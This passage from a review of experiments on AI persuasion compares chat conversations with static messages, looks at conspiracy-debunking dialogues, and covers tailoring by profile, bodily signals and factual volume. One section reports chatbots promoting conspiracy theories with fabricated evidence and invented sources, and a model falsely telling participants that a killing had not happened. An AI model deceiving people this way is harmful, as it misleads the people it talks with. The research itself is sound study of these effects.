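Conversation may do more to improve people's views of their opponents. In the experiment about schools, both kinds of conversation made participants more willing to regard people on the other side as reasonable and worthy of respect, while the single messages did not. Argyle and colleagues suspect this was because GPT-4 often argued for tolerance in those conversations. They found no such effect for immigration. In Walter's experiment, only the AI chat increased participants' agreement that their opponents share their moral values,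 by 2.9 points out of 100. These effects are too inconsistent to support strong conclusions, but a study that measures only policy attitudes would not detect them.

### Changed answers and a list of rebuttals

In Havin and Kleinman's study, people changed 19.2 percent of their yes-or-no answers after chatting with a GPT-4 bot and 18.4 percent after reading its paragraphs. Each condition had 50 people answering five questions, so the difference was 48 changed answers against 46. Even if all 250 answers in a condition were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about seven percentage points. Conversations could therefore have changed a third more answers than paragraphs without the study detecting it. Conversations with a human changed 23.6 percent of answers and paragraphs by a human changed 21.2 percent, another small difference in the same direction.

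The count also includes changes both toward and away from the bot's opinion. The researchers gave the bot random opinions, so it agreed with participants on some questions from the start. People who chatted with the bot mostly changed the answers it disagreed with and kept the ones it agreed with. People who read the bot's paragraphs did this less consistently, and some abandoned an answer the bot had supported. The chats may therefore have persuaded more people than the paragraphs did, even though the totals are nearly equal.

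The chatbot that Altay and colleagues built to defend genetically modified food also did no better than a list of the same rebuttals. The chatbot's users chose which rebuttals to read, and someone reading a list can do much the same by skipping the parts that don't concern her. The result is therefore weak evidence about a language model that responds to a person's own words.

### Why the results differ

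Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues say that their results "conclusively demonstrate" the advantage of conversation, and contrast them sharply with those of Argyle and colleagues. How much the results differ depends on what one expects a conversation to add. If it increases the effect of a single message by about half, as it did with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, a conversation would move people 4.5 points where a message moves them 3. That gain of 1.5 points is at the very edge of what Argyle and colleagues could detect, so their finding fits a proportional gain fairly well. If a conversation instead adds about 3 points regardless of the message's effect, their experiments should have detected the gain. None of these studies can show which assumption is better.

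Low statistical power is a less convincing explanation for Walter's result, because the estimates there favour the text. A better explanation is that much of conversation's advantage comes from the amount of material it provides. Conversation was more persuasive than a single 200-word message, but not more persuasive than a full list of arguments.

A rough calculation suggests that checkable claims explain only part of GPT-4o's gain from conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points, and their conversations contained 5.6 claims on average. Even if the static message had contained no claims, this difference would account for only about 1.7 of the 2.94 points that GPT-4o gained from conversation. The calculation is fragile because the average covers many models, and GPT-4o's own conversations may have contained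 more claims. An AI can also persuade without stating a checkable fact, for instance by explaining a trade-off.

The number of turns is a poor explanation for the different results, and a model evidently doesn't persuade better just because it has more replies to work with. Argyle and colleagues required six turns, close to the average of seven in the British studies. People also wrote fewer messages to GPT-4.5 than to GPT-4o (5.8 against 7.5), yet the advantage of conversation was slightly larger with GPT-4.5. One strategy in the British studies, deep canvassing, told the model to draw out people's views before arguing. In the GPT-4o study's main comparison of strategies, it produced the longest conversations, averaging 7.7 messages from the participant, but it persuaded people less than the plain instruction to be persuasive. The motivational interviews in the American experiments, which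 also relied on listening, were similarly disappointing.

Time may matter more than the number of turns. Nine minutes is considerably longer than the American sessions, and people who spend longer on a subject may think about it more. But time and volume increased together in these experiments, so the results can't separate their effects.

Differences between models can't account for the whole disagreement either, because GPT-4o was more persuasive in conversation than in a single message in the British study but not in Walter's. The model does affect how persuasive each format is. In the British study, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, more than conversations with two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B (5.2 points) and Qwen 1.5 14B (4.9 points). A stronger model than any of these might make better use of people's replies.

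The topics also differed. Immigration and the politics of teaching divide Americans deeply, and most people will have heard the main arguments before. For their comparison with GPT-4o, the British team chose ten policies with moderate public support, which may have left more room for movement. The American experiments only tried to persuade people who disagreed, which should have made the effects larger, since in the British studies people who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for participants as a whole. A proper test of whether the topic matters would compare a conversation and a text separately on each of many issues, with enough people per issue to detect a difference of a few points.

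The static texts probably also differed in quality. Argyle and colleagues told GPT-4 to act as an expert in persuasive messages and follow a series of steps. Walter used a list of arguments that he had checked for accuracy. The British static message came from a much simpler instruction with a strict length requirement. A better text leaves less for a conversation to add, although the British message still moved people by 6 to 7 points, more than any of the American texts did. The studies used different scales and participants, so it is hard to tell whether the British text was stronger.

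### How much of the advantage could be adaptation

None of the studies gave both groups the same material while varying only whether the persuader could respond to replies.

| Study | Single text | How well the content matched | Advantage of conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, GPT-4o | 200 words | Same model and policies, but one message against nine | 2.94 points |
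| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, GPT-4.5 | 200 words | Same model and policies, but one message against seven | 3.60 points |
| Argyle and colleagues | One message, generic or fitted to the person | Similar main arguments, but one message against six turns | No clear difference |
| Walter | List of ten arguments | Same arguments available, but AI chats typically used four | None, with the text slightly ahead |
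| Havin and Kleinman | One paragraph per question | Similar instructions, but the bot could choose new arguments | 0.8 percentage points more changed answers |
| Altay and colleagues | List of rebuttals | Same rebuttals, but chatbot users saw only those they picked | None |

The measured advantage of a conversation, *D*, is best thought of as a sum:

D = A + V + T + E.

Here *A* is the gain from responding to the person's replies, *V* from additional words and claims, *T* from additional time and attention, and *E* from the effort of writing. If *V*, *T* and *E* are all zero or positive, *A* can be no larger than *D*. On that assumption, adaptation to replies added at most 2.94 points in the conversations with GPT-4o and 3.60 in those with GPT-4.5, or about 4.5 points at the upper ends of the confidence intervals. If the additional words and claims alone added 2 points, adaptation could have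 added at most 0.94 with GPT-4o.

The assumption is reasonable for the British studies, where the conversation contained far more material than the message. There is also some evidence that *E* is small. In an earlier experiment with 811 people on American support for Ukraine, Walter compared a persuasive chatbot with a control chatbot that discussed the subject without trying to change anyone's mind. The persuasive chatbot brought people 0.39 steps closer to the middle than the control did. The gap between liberals and conservatives did not change among people who talked to the control chatbot, so writing about the subject did not moderate their views by itself. But the control chatbot had instructions to make people feel validated and more confident, which could have cancelled a small effect of writing.

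The limit no longer holds if one of the other components is negative. In Walter's comparison of formats, the AI chat used fewer of the arguments than the text contained, so *V* may well have been negative. Adaptation could then have helped without making the chat better than the text. Asking people to respond might also lead them to defend their position, which would make *E* negative. The studies that found no difference therefore don't prove that adaptation has no benefit.

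Adding up separate gains is a simplification. Someone may keep reading because the persuader can answer their objections, and the additional material would then have an effect only because the model adapts. In that case, there is no single correct way to divide the advantage between *A* and *V*.

The upper limit on adaptation's effect is much lower for lasting change. After a month, the attitudes of people who had talked to GPT-4o and people who had read its message differed by only 0.17 points. Any effect of adaptation would be only part of that difference, because the conversation also differed from the message in other ways.

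## Dialogues that reduced conspiracy beliefs

People who believe that NASA faked the moon landing can have quite different reasons. One may wonder why the flag seems to wave without wind, while another distrusts anything the government announced during the Cold War. A general rebuttal will leave many readers' reasons unanswered. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that this was why attempts to debunk conspiracy theories had usually achieved little. They expected a language model to do better because it has information on almost any theory and can respond to the evidence that a particular believer finds convincing.

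Dialogues with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect was still there two months later. But the model was given each person's reasons for their belief before it wrote its first message. A personal letter could have used the same reasons, so the result is only weak evidence that the replies that followed made the model more persuasive.

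### What the model knew before it started

The two main experiments had 2,190 participants, all Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. They first described the theory in their own words, then gave the evidence or events that had persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each account into one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis left out anyone who gave a rating below 50.

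Participants were then randomly assigned either to discuss their theory with the model or to chat with it about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs are better. For conversations about the theory, the model's instructions were to "very effectively persuade" the person to drop the belief, and they included the theory, the person's reasons and the rating. The software also placed the written reasons at the start of the transcript, as though the person had just typed them into the chat, so the model's first message already responded to that person's evidence. The person wrote back, and the model replied with the whole exchange in its prompt. The conversation ended after three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average, and the model's messages often ran to several hundred words.

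In the first experiment, these conversations lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated chats (95 percent confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, which dropped a preliminary questionnaire and reworded the opening question, the difference was 12.3 points. More than a quarter of the people who discussed their theory in the first experiment ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

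The team recontacted participants in the first experiment after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation. Even if everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. By contrast, GPT-4o's conversations about British policies lost more than half of their effect within a month. This may be because people keep hearing arguments about public policy from both sides, whereas someone who has learned why the flag on the moon stood out from its pole may never hear a good counterargument.

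The study does not establish that the conversation itself made the effect last, because no group read a rebuttal without a conversation. The control group shows only that chatting with an AI and answering the same question twice do not lower belief by themselves. Participants also did not rate their belief between rounds, so nearly all of the fall could have come after the model's first message, which responded only to the opening statement, or it could have built up as the model dealt with successive objections. Later studies of this kind also measured belief only before and after the whole conversation.

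### Removing one ingredient at a time

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested which parts of the dialogue the effect depended on. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 believers each had one of eight versions of a three-round conversation with GPT-4. The baseline version closely followed the 2024 design, and each of the others changed one feature.

| Version | What changed | Words written by the AI | Fall in belief, in points |
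| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Nothing | 1,226 | 10.9 |
| Just the facts | The AI had to inform and not persuade | 1,340 | 11.6 |
| Concise | The AI had to keep its messages as short as possible | 588 | 13.8 |
| Adversarial | Participants expected a debate | 1,262 | 11.9 |
| Overt | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 1,254 | 9.1 |
| Abstracted summary | The rated sentence left out the participant's evidence | 1,229 | 13.3 |
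| Belief first | Participants rated the theory before giving their evidence | 1,258 | 10.3 |
| No facts | The AI could not use evidence or reasoning | 829 | 3.8 |

Only the ban on evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect, by about 7 points after adjustment for initial belief. An earlier abstract of the paper called that version's result a null effect, but the final figures show a small, statistically significant fall in belief. The other six changes made no detectable difference, but each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the baseline effect. A feature that contributed 2 or 3 points would probably have gone unnoticed.

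The concise version gives the best evidence on whether the amount of material matters. The AI wrote about half as many words and made a third fewer factual claims (about 18 against 26) than in the baseline, yet belief fell at least as far. The data are compatible with an effect anywhere from 1.5 points smaller than the baseline's to 6.9 points larger. Extra material therefore seems to have added little at these lengths. But 18 claims is still a lot for a short chat, and the result doesn't show how well two or three would have worked.

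The weak version can't separate the effect of facts from that of responsiveness. The AI could still see everything people wrote, but because it was not allowed to use counterevidence, alternative explanations or reasoning, it couldn't answer their objections. One participant was 83 percent sure that the US government had faked the moon landing, and the AI compared the theory to a thrilling book or movie. When the researchers asked participants why they had or had not found the AI persuasive, 24 percent of those in this version complained that it strayed off topic or engaged only superficially, compared with 4 percent in the others.

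No version of the AI removed only the tailoring. Even the one meant to inform people rather than persuade them had instructions to address in detail any claims they made. All seven effective versions combined evidence with a response to the person's own reasons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of good evidence from the effect of choosing it for a particular believer.

GPT-4o also rated each of the AI's messages for 16 strategies, such as presenting conflicting evidence or building rapport, and the analysis used the ratings of the first message. Belief fell 4.9 points further for each standard deviation increase in that message's reliance on facts and evidence. Rapport made no difference. These are correlations, and some theories may be easier to rebut with facts. Ratings of the second and third messages could show whether the AI changed its approach after a reply, but not whether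 the change helped, because participants didn't rate their belief between rounds.

Participants whose belief had fallen mostly credited the AI's facts, evidence and logic. Graham and Coppock's work suggests that people are poor judges of what changed their minds, so these reports are only mild support for the idea that the AI's facts and reasoning persuaded them. Some participants who had not changed their minds said they already agreed with the AI, although it had argued against them. A persuader reading their replies could easily have concluded, mistakenly, that it had persuaded them.

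### One message instead of three rounds

The second experiment in *Just the Facts* comes closer to isolating the effect of the later replies. It had 903 participants and used GPT-5.2, a much newer model. One group had the usual three-round conversation, another read a single message from the AI, and a control group chatted about an unrelated topic.

For both the single message and the conversation, the AI had the person's theory, written reasons and belief rating. Its instructions were also the same, except that it was told not to end the single message with a question. Both groups therefore received an answer to their opening statement, but only people in the conversation could reply and get two more messages.

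| Group | Participants | Fall in belief, in points | Share of believers who ended below the midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-round conversation | 336 | 14.6 | 23.1% |
| Single tailored message | 364 | 11.8 | 16.8% |
| Unrelated chat | 203 | 1.4 | 1.5% |

After adjustment for initial belief, the conversation lowered belief by 2.8 points more than the message did, with a 95 percent interval from just below zero to 5.7. The team estimated that the message had 79 percent of the conversation's effect, though the data were compatible with 58 to 101 percent. A Bayesian comparison favoured no difference between the two formats by odds of about two to one, which is too weak to establish whether they differ.

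Dropout may have made the conversation look more effective than it was. About 5 percent of the people who began it left before the final rating, compared with fewer than 1 percent of those who received the message. If everyone who left kept their original belief, the conversation's advantage over the message shrinks to 2.2 points.

The 2.8-point advantage is close to the 2.94 and 3.60 points that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured for conversations over short messages about British policies. But as a share of the message's effect, the gain is only 27 percent here, compared with about half in the British studies. This would fit the idea that a conversation adds a roughly constant number of points regardless of the message's effect, but the upper end of the interval is also compatible with a gain of half.

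As in the British studies, the lead of 2.8 points is an upper limit on the gain from adapting to later replies, provided the extra text, time and writing did not weaken the effect. At the top of the interval, the limit would be 5.7 points. The concise version in the first experiment suggests that the extra text may not have mattered much, in which case the other components would explain more of the lead. But that experiment used an older model, and its chats kept all three rounds.

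A small average effect can also come from a large effect on a few people. The second and third messages may help a lot to persuade someone with an unanswered objection, but not someone the first message already convinced. If only a quarter of participants benefited from the further rounds, an average of 2.8 points would mean about 11 points for each of them. The share who ended below the midpoint was 6 percentage points higher after the conversation than after the message, which would be consistent with this explanation. But the team did not plan that analysis in advance, and by a rough calculation a difference of this size is only borderline significant.

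### A list of facts about two shootings

For old conspiracy theories, a model can draw on decades of published rebuttals. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested dialogues on theories that were only days old. The first experiment took place 3 to 11 days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and the second 6 to 8 days after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analyses included 472 people who suspected a conspiracy in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second.

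Half of the participants talked for at least five rounds with Google's Gemini model, which tried to persuade them that there was no conspiracy. A quarter read a fact-checked list of 15 pieces of information with sources, and the rest debated with the model about cats and dogs. The conspiracy dialogues lasted 6.9 minutes on average.

The dialogue lowered belief in the theory that participants had described in their own words by 7.0 points more than the unrelated chat after the Trump shooting, and by 7.5 points more after the Kirk shooting. Compared with the list, it lowered belief by 5.6 points more (1.5 to 9.7) for Trump and 6.5 points more (3.4 to 9.5) for Kirk, so the list lowered belief by only about one point more than the unrelated chat. The dialogue also did better than the list by 3 to 6 points on questions about a cover-up and about hidden factors, although the cover-up difference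 just missed statistical significance for Trump. It did not raise trust in the official explanation significantly more than the list did in either experiment.

More people dropped out of the dialogues than out of the list condition. After the Trump shooting, 32 people left the dialogue and nobody left the list condition. The main analysis assumes that people who dropped out kept their original beliefs. Under more pessimistic assumptions, the dialogue still outperforms the list for Kirk, but its advantage is uncertain for Trump.

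These are large differences between a conversation and a static text with similar facts. In the Kirk experiment, the list repeated the facts in the model's instructions almost word for word. (The model could also check facts on the web, but it still told seven of the eligible participants that Kirk had not been murdered.) The overlap was looser in the Trump experiment, where the list left out the instructions' points that there was no evidence of a staged attack and that rumours had named the wrong gunman.

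The dialogue and the list contained similar facts, but only the dialogue used them to argue against a conspiracy. The list began with advice to separate speculation from fact and then reported what investigators knew, without explaining why any of it counted against a conspiracy. It included, for instance, the fact that the authorities had not revealed a motive for Kirk's killing, which someone who already suspected a cover-up might take as support. The model was instructed to make the strongest case it could and had at least five messages in which to do so. The dialogue's advantage over the list therefore combines the effects of argument, length and time with the effect of tailoring the case to the person.

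Costello, Rabb and colleagues also classified every sentence the model wrote. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the model used less evidence and reasoning than in dialogues about well-known conspiracies. It more often urged caution about what nobody yet knew, pointed to credible sources and asked open questions. Belief still fell about as far as it did after the Kirk shooting, when the model had more information to use. Such dialogues can evidently work by means other than supplying counterevidence, and a fair static comparison would have been an essay that argued for caution in the same way.

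The team also surveyed some people who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life after the second attempt, two months later. Those who had been in the dialogue were less likely to say that the truth would be hidden from most people. A similar test after the Kirk experiment, using a later mass shooting, found no such effect. Both analyses combined the list readers with the people who had chatted about pets, so they do not show whether the dialogue's advantage over the list lasted.

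### The messenger and the kind of argument

In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether people defer to an AI because they regard it as neutral or unusually knowledgeable, in which case its skill in answering them would matter less. The 955 participants believed either a conspiracy theory or another kind of claim with little evidence behind it. The researchers described the same model to some participants as an AI tool and to others as a human expert, and varied whether it wrote in a human-like conversational tone. Belief fell in every condition, and neither the description nor the tone made a significant difference.

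Trust in AI seems to make the dialogues somewhat more effective. *Just the Facts* combines three experiments with 2,594 participants and finds that each additional point of trust on a seven-point scale went with a drop in belief about 2 points larger. But the dialogue still lowered belief by nearly 11 points among people with fairly low trust, so deference to the AI can't explain most of the effect.

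*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of tailoring in two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Participants described the claim they found convincing. One version of the AI dialogue tailored its information to the person, and the other tailored its appeal to their values. Both reduced confidence in the claim more than an unrelated dialogue or a plain statement that the claim was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly.

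Both versions tailored their arguments to the specific claim that the participant had written down. The comparison is therefore between two ways of tailoring, and it doesn't show how well a well-argued but general rebuttal would have worked. The plain statement can't stand in for such a rebuttal because it gave no reasons.

### The same format can spread conspiracy theories

Conversation might favour the truth because, unlike someone reading a leaflet, a person in a chat can ask for evidence and see whether the answer holds up. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only those who rated it between 25 and 75 could take part. The researchers then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against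 the theory. As in the earlier studies, each conversation opened with the person's own description.

| AI persuader | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
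| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

With GPT-4o, conversations raised belief about as much as they lowered it, unless the instructions required accuracy. The three newer models, from Anthropic, Google and xAI, all produced large changes in both directions, but differed in which direction worked better. These experiments had no control group, so estimating the rise and fall separately requires assuming that belief would have stayed the same without the conversations, as it nearly did in the control groups of earlier studies. The difference between the two randomly assigned groups (25.7 points for the first model in the table) does not depend on that assumption.

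One participant was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and rated the idea at 49. Standard GPT-4o supported it with fabricated evidence, and the rating rose to 99. A second conversation corrected the false claims, and the rating fell to 10. Everyone whose AI had argued for a theory received such a correction. In the first experiment, these corrections lowered belief by 19.2 points on average, to below its original level.

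Being able to ask questions evidently gave people little protection against false claims. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them, although an automated fact-check found that 27 percent of the claims supporting the theories were false, compared with 12 percent of the claims against them. If a person asks where a claim comes from, a model that is free to invent evidence can also invent a source.

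Instructions made more difference than the format. When GPT-4o had to argue accurately, it refused to argue for the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was assigned to, and belief fell in those conversations. When it did argue for the theory, it still achieved 64 percent of the standard model's effect, partly by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored instructions to promote a conspiracy theory and argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points.

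The AI had some advantages when it argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued in favour. In the fourth, participants also wrote mock social media posts. Arguments against a theory made people much less willing to post in its favour, while arguments for it had little effect on what they would post. But the conversational format helped the AI shift average belief whichever side it argued.

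Participants in the experiments sent four or five messages totaling about 120 words, while the AI wrote between 820 and 2,580 words, depending on the experiment. Most of the text was therefore the AI's argument, though a few words from a participant can still reveal the objection the AI needs to answer.

### How much later replies could add

Only one experiment can put an upper limit on the effect of responding to later replies. The whole conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points relative to the control group, and a single message tailored to one statement from the participant lowered it by 10.3. Responding to later replies therefore accounted for at most a modest part of the average effect, provided that the other differences between the formats did not make the conversation less persuasive.

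We don't know how much of the 10.3 points came from tailoring the message to the person's statement. The list of facts about the two shootings had an effect of only about a point, but comparing it with the tailored message would be misleading because the list contained no arguments and the theories were different. A better comparison would be a yoked control, in which each person reads the answer written for someone who believes the same theory for different reasons. If that answer worked nearly as well, the quality of the evidence would explain most of the effect, and even the initial tailoring would matter little.

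Testing the effect of the later replies would require a third group, whose members talked to a model that couldn't see what they wrote back. A belief rating after each message would show when people changed their minds, although repeated questions might themselves affect the answers. The researchers would also need to ask again after a month or two, because the 2024 study found a lasting effect from conversation but did not compare it with static text, and *Just the Facts* compared the two formats only immediately afterwards.

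## Experiments on personal information, bodily signals and volume of facts

Researchers can learn more about one feature of a conversation by giving everyone in an experiment a conversation and varying only that feature. They have varied what the persuader knows about a person beforehand, what it can sense about the person's body during the chat, and how much it can write. The amount of factual material seems to matter most. A profile of the person adds little, and the only experiment on bodily signals is too small to settle much. None of these experiments used a yoked control or hid people's replies from the model, so they provide only indirect evidence on the value of replies.

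### A profile of the person

In about half of the conversations in their British studies, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave the model a profile of the participant. In the later studies, the profile included the participant's initial rating and written reasons, along with their age, gender, education, politics, trust in AI, and how much the issue mattered to them. The team had also trained some of the models on conversations that included such profiles.

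Profiles made conversations 0.43 points more persuasive on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Conversations without a profile moved people 8.5 points, so the gain was about 5 percent. Eleven separate estimates for different studies and types of model ranged from −0.20 to 0.94 points.

The model could read the person's replies whether or not it had a profile, so this comparison measures only the value of having information in advance. It does not show that replies are equally unhelpful. For example, someone who has just written that net zero would push up her heating bill will probably say so again when a chatbot starts arguing for it, so a model without her profile gets this information only one message later than a model with it.

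As a rough illustration, if each of the seven turns in an average conversation contributed equally to the 8.5 points, a turn would add about 1.2 points and a profile about a third as much. A profile would give a small head start like this if people's first replies revealed much of the same information.

A profile also can't include someone's reaction to an argument they haven't heard yet. The nurse could have written on a questionnaire that she drives home at five in the morning, but she couldn't have said whether an exemption for those hours would satisfy her.

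Still, the small gain is some evidence against a large benefit from replies. Tailoring helps only if different arguments work on different people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues see their result as supporting theories that people respond to the same message in much the same way. If those theories are right, a model gains little from choosing arguments to suit each person, whether it learns about them from a profile or from replies. Volume may also make this choice matter less, as it did in the hidden-objection model.

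Single messages can help separate these explanations because readers don't reply, so a profile can't duplicate what the model would learn from replies. In the GPT-4o study, 749 people read a message written with their profile and 754 read a generic one. The estimate of 0.43 points excludes these people, and a difference of a point or two could easily go undetected in groups of this size.

In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) discuss an earlier experiment in which a language model tailored political messages to people's demographics. The tailoring did not make the messages more persuasive, but the experiment tested only one model and one way of instructing it, and Hackenburg and Margetts expect that others may find a benefit. Demographic facts may also be a poor guide to people's objections, since a campaign can know the nurse's age and education without knowing when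 she drives home.

### Demographic data in debates

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reported what looked like a much larger benefit from demographic data. In the study, 900 Americans debated questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each argued for a randomly chosen side against either GPT-4 or another participant. The debates lasted about ten minutes and had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. In half of them, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

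The odds of participants agreeing more with the opposing side were 81.2 percent higher (26.0 to 160.7) when they faced GPT-4 with the data than when they faced a human without it. In a simpler analysis, the difference was 0.36 steps on a five-point scale, or about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When GPT-4 didn't have the data, the odds were 21.9 percent higher than with a human opponent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human opponents did no better with the data than without it.

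The 81.2 percent combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the effect of the data, which the original paper reported as statistically significant (p = 0.04). *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) replaced that result because of a calculation error. The odds were 48.7 percent higher with the data, but the interval runs from −2.9 to 127.6 percent (p = 0.07), so the data may have helped GPT-4 a great deal or not at all. Each of these two groups had only 150 people, whereas the British estimate draws on tens of thousands of conversations.

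If the benefit is real, the debate format might explain why it was larger than in the British conversations. Participants had to defend an assigned side whatever they believed, so their arguments revealed less about their own views. GPT-4 could respond to them only twice, and its instructions limited it to one or two sentences each time. Information from before the debate should help more when replies reveal little and the persuader has no room for several arguments. How GPT-4 used this information is unclear, because its writing style was almost the same with and without it. Salvi and colleagues suspect that it chose different issues to raise.

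### Heart rate and pupil size

A person's body may also reveal something during a conversation that the person doesn't say. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot persuades better when it receives bodily signals such as heart rate and pupil size. Their 24 participants each had four spoken conversations while wearing a virtual reality headset that measured these signals. In messages of at most two sentences, GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion the participant held on a topic such as AI in education.

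In two of the four conversations, the software gave the model a summary of the signals at every turn. Each summary covered the time from when the chatbot's message appeared to when the participant finished replying. It included the participant's resting heart rate and pupil size and how much each had varied. In the other two conversations, participants wore the same headset but the model received no signals. Participants didn't know that the chatbot might receive this information until the researchers told them after the first two conversations.

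With the signals, participants moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale (0.06 to 1.07). Opinions moved towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with signals and 12 of 46 without, and away from it in six conversations of each kind. (Three conversations didn't count because the participant had started at the midpoint.)

On a scale from 0 to 100, 0.57 points would be about 9.5. That is as large as the effect of an entire conversation in the British studies, and more than 20 times the gain from a profile. It would be surprising if heart rate and pupil size helped a chatbot that much, since it could already read everything people said. With only 24 participants, the estimate is also very imprecise, and the lower end of the interval is one point out of 100.

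When the model received the signals, it also had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt. In those conversations, 68 percent of its messages contained a question mark, compared with 92 percent when it did not receive the signals, and the conversations were about 0.8 turns shorter. A chatbot that makes more statements and asks fewer questions might be more persuasive even if it has no information about how the listener feels.

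In a preliminary test, four judges looked for signs that the chatbot was adapting to emotion. They saw such signs in 99.6 percent of their judgements when the model had both the signals and an instruction to use them, 15.1 percent when it had only the instruction, and 2.8 percent when it had only the signals. The instruction alone therefore rarely produced a visible change. But the judges did not assess whether the chatbot had read people's emotions correctly, and arbitrary numbers might have changed its tone just as much. Giving the model another participant's heart rate, with the same instructions, would test this.

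Participants also rated how persuasive the chatbot was on a scale from 1 to 7. While they didn't know that it could receive the signals, they rated it 1.42 points higher with the signals than without them. After the researchers told them, the difference shrank to 0.33 points. This may be because people become more critical once they know about such a tactic, but the conversations in which they knew always came last, so the order could also explain it.

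### Instructions to use facts

The evidence about the volume of facts is much stronger. In most of their conversations, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave the model one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The simplest told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, and the table compares the other instructions with this one.

| Instruction | Difference in persuasive effect, in points |
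| --- | --- |
| Present facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Switch between all the strategies as needed | +1.37 |
| Argue like a professional debater | +1.26 |
| Point to what other people think | +0.04 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.78 |
| Listen first, then argue (deep canvassing) | −1.53 |

Instructing the AI to use facts raised the persuasive effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points, a gain of 27 percent. It also produced the most checkable claims. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise.

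The model could adapt by switching strategies during the conversation. It had descriptions of all the strategies and could use whichever was most persuasive. It did better than with the simplest instruction but worse than when it relied on facts throughout, possibly because the model judged poorly which strategy was working. Appealing to a person's moral values and listening first also depended on what the person said, and both did worse than the simplest instruction.

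These results suggest that supplying facts adds more to a model's persuasiveness than choosing a rhetorical style to suit the person. They don't show that responding to people is useless, because every instruction allowed it. The instruction to use facts, for instance, also included addressing common misconceptions.

Instructions that led models to make more claims tended to be more persuasive, but not always. In the first set of conversations, models told to debate made an average of 5.7 claims and models told to use facts made 8.9, yet the debating models persuaded people at least as well. Across instructions, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. In a wider analysis that also covered differences in models and training, the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effects.

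When models made more claims, those claims also tended to be less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time when told to use facts, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. To find out whether false claims were more persuasive, the researchers told another model, Llama 3.1 405B, to invent evidence whenever that would help. This instruction persuaded people no better than the ordinary one to use facts, but the test was weak because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

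### AI against champion debaters

Human persuaders also adapt to what people say, and one might expect experienced ones to do it well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared human persuaders with AI in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first three experiments, which measured attitudes to British policies, the researchers told the models to rely on facts, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier studies. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

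The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships and professional canvassers. The debaters could choose their issues and research them in advance, had about five practice conversations each, and competed for bonuses of £1,000. The 19 canvassers in the third experiment had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and they received the issues a week in advance.

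The AI was more persuasive than every group it was compared with. In the first two experiments, it moved people 13.9 points relative to the control group. It moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did by one estimate, and 6.0 points more by another that used only AI conversations from the same experiment as the debaters. The canvassers moved people 6.9 points, 5.9 points less than the AI did in the canvassers' experiment.

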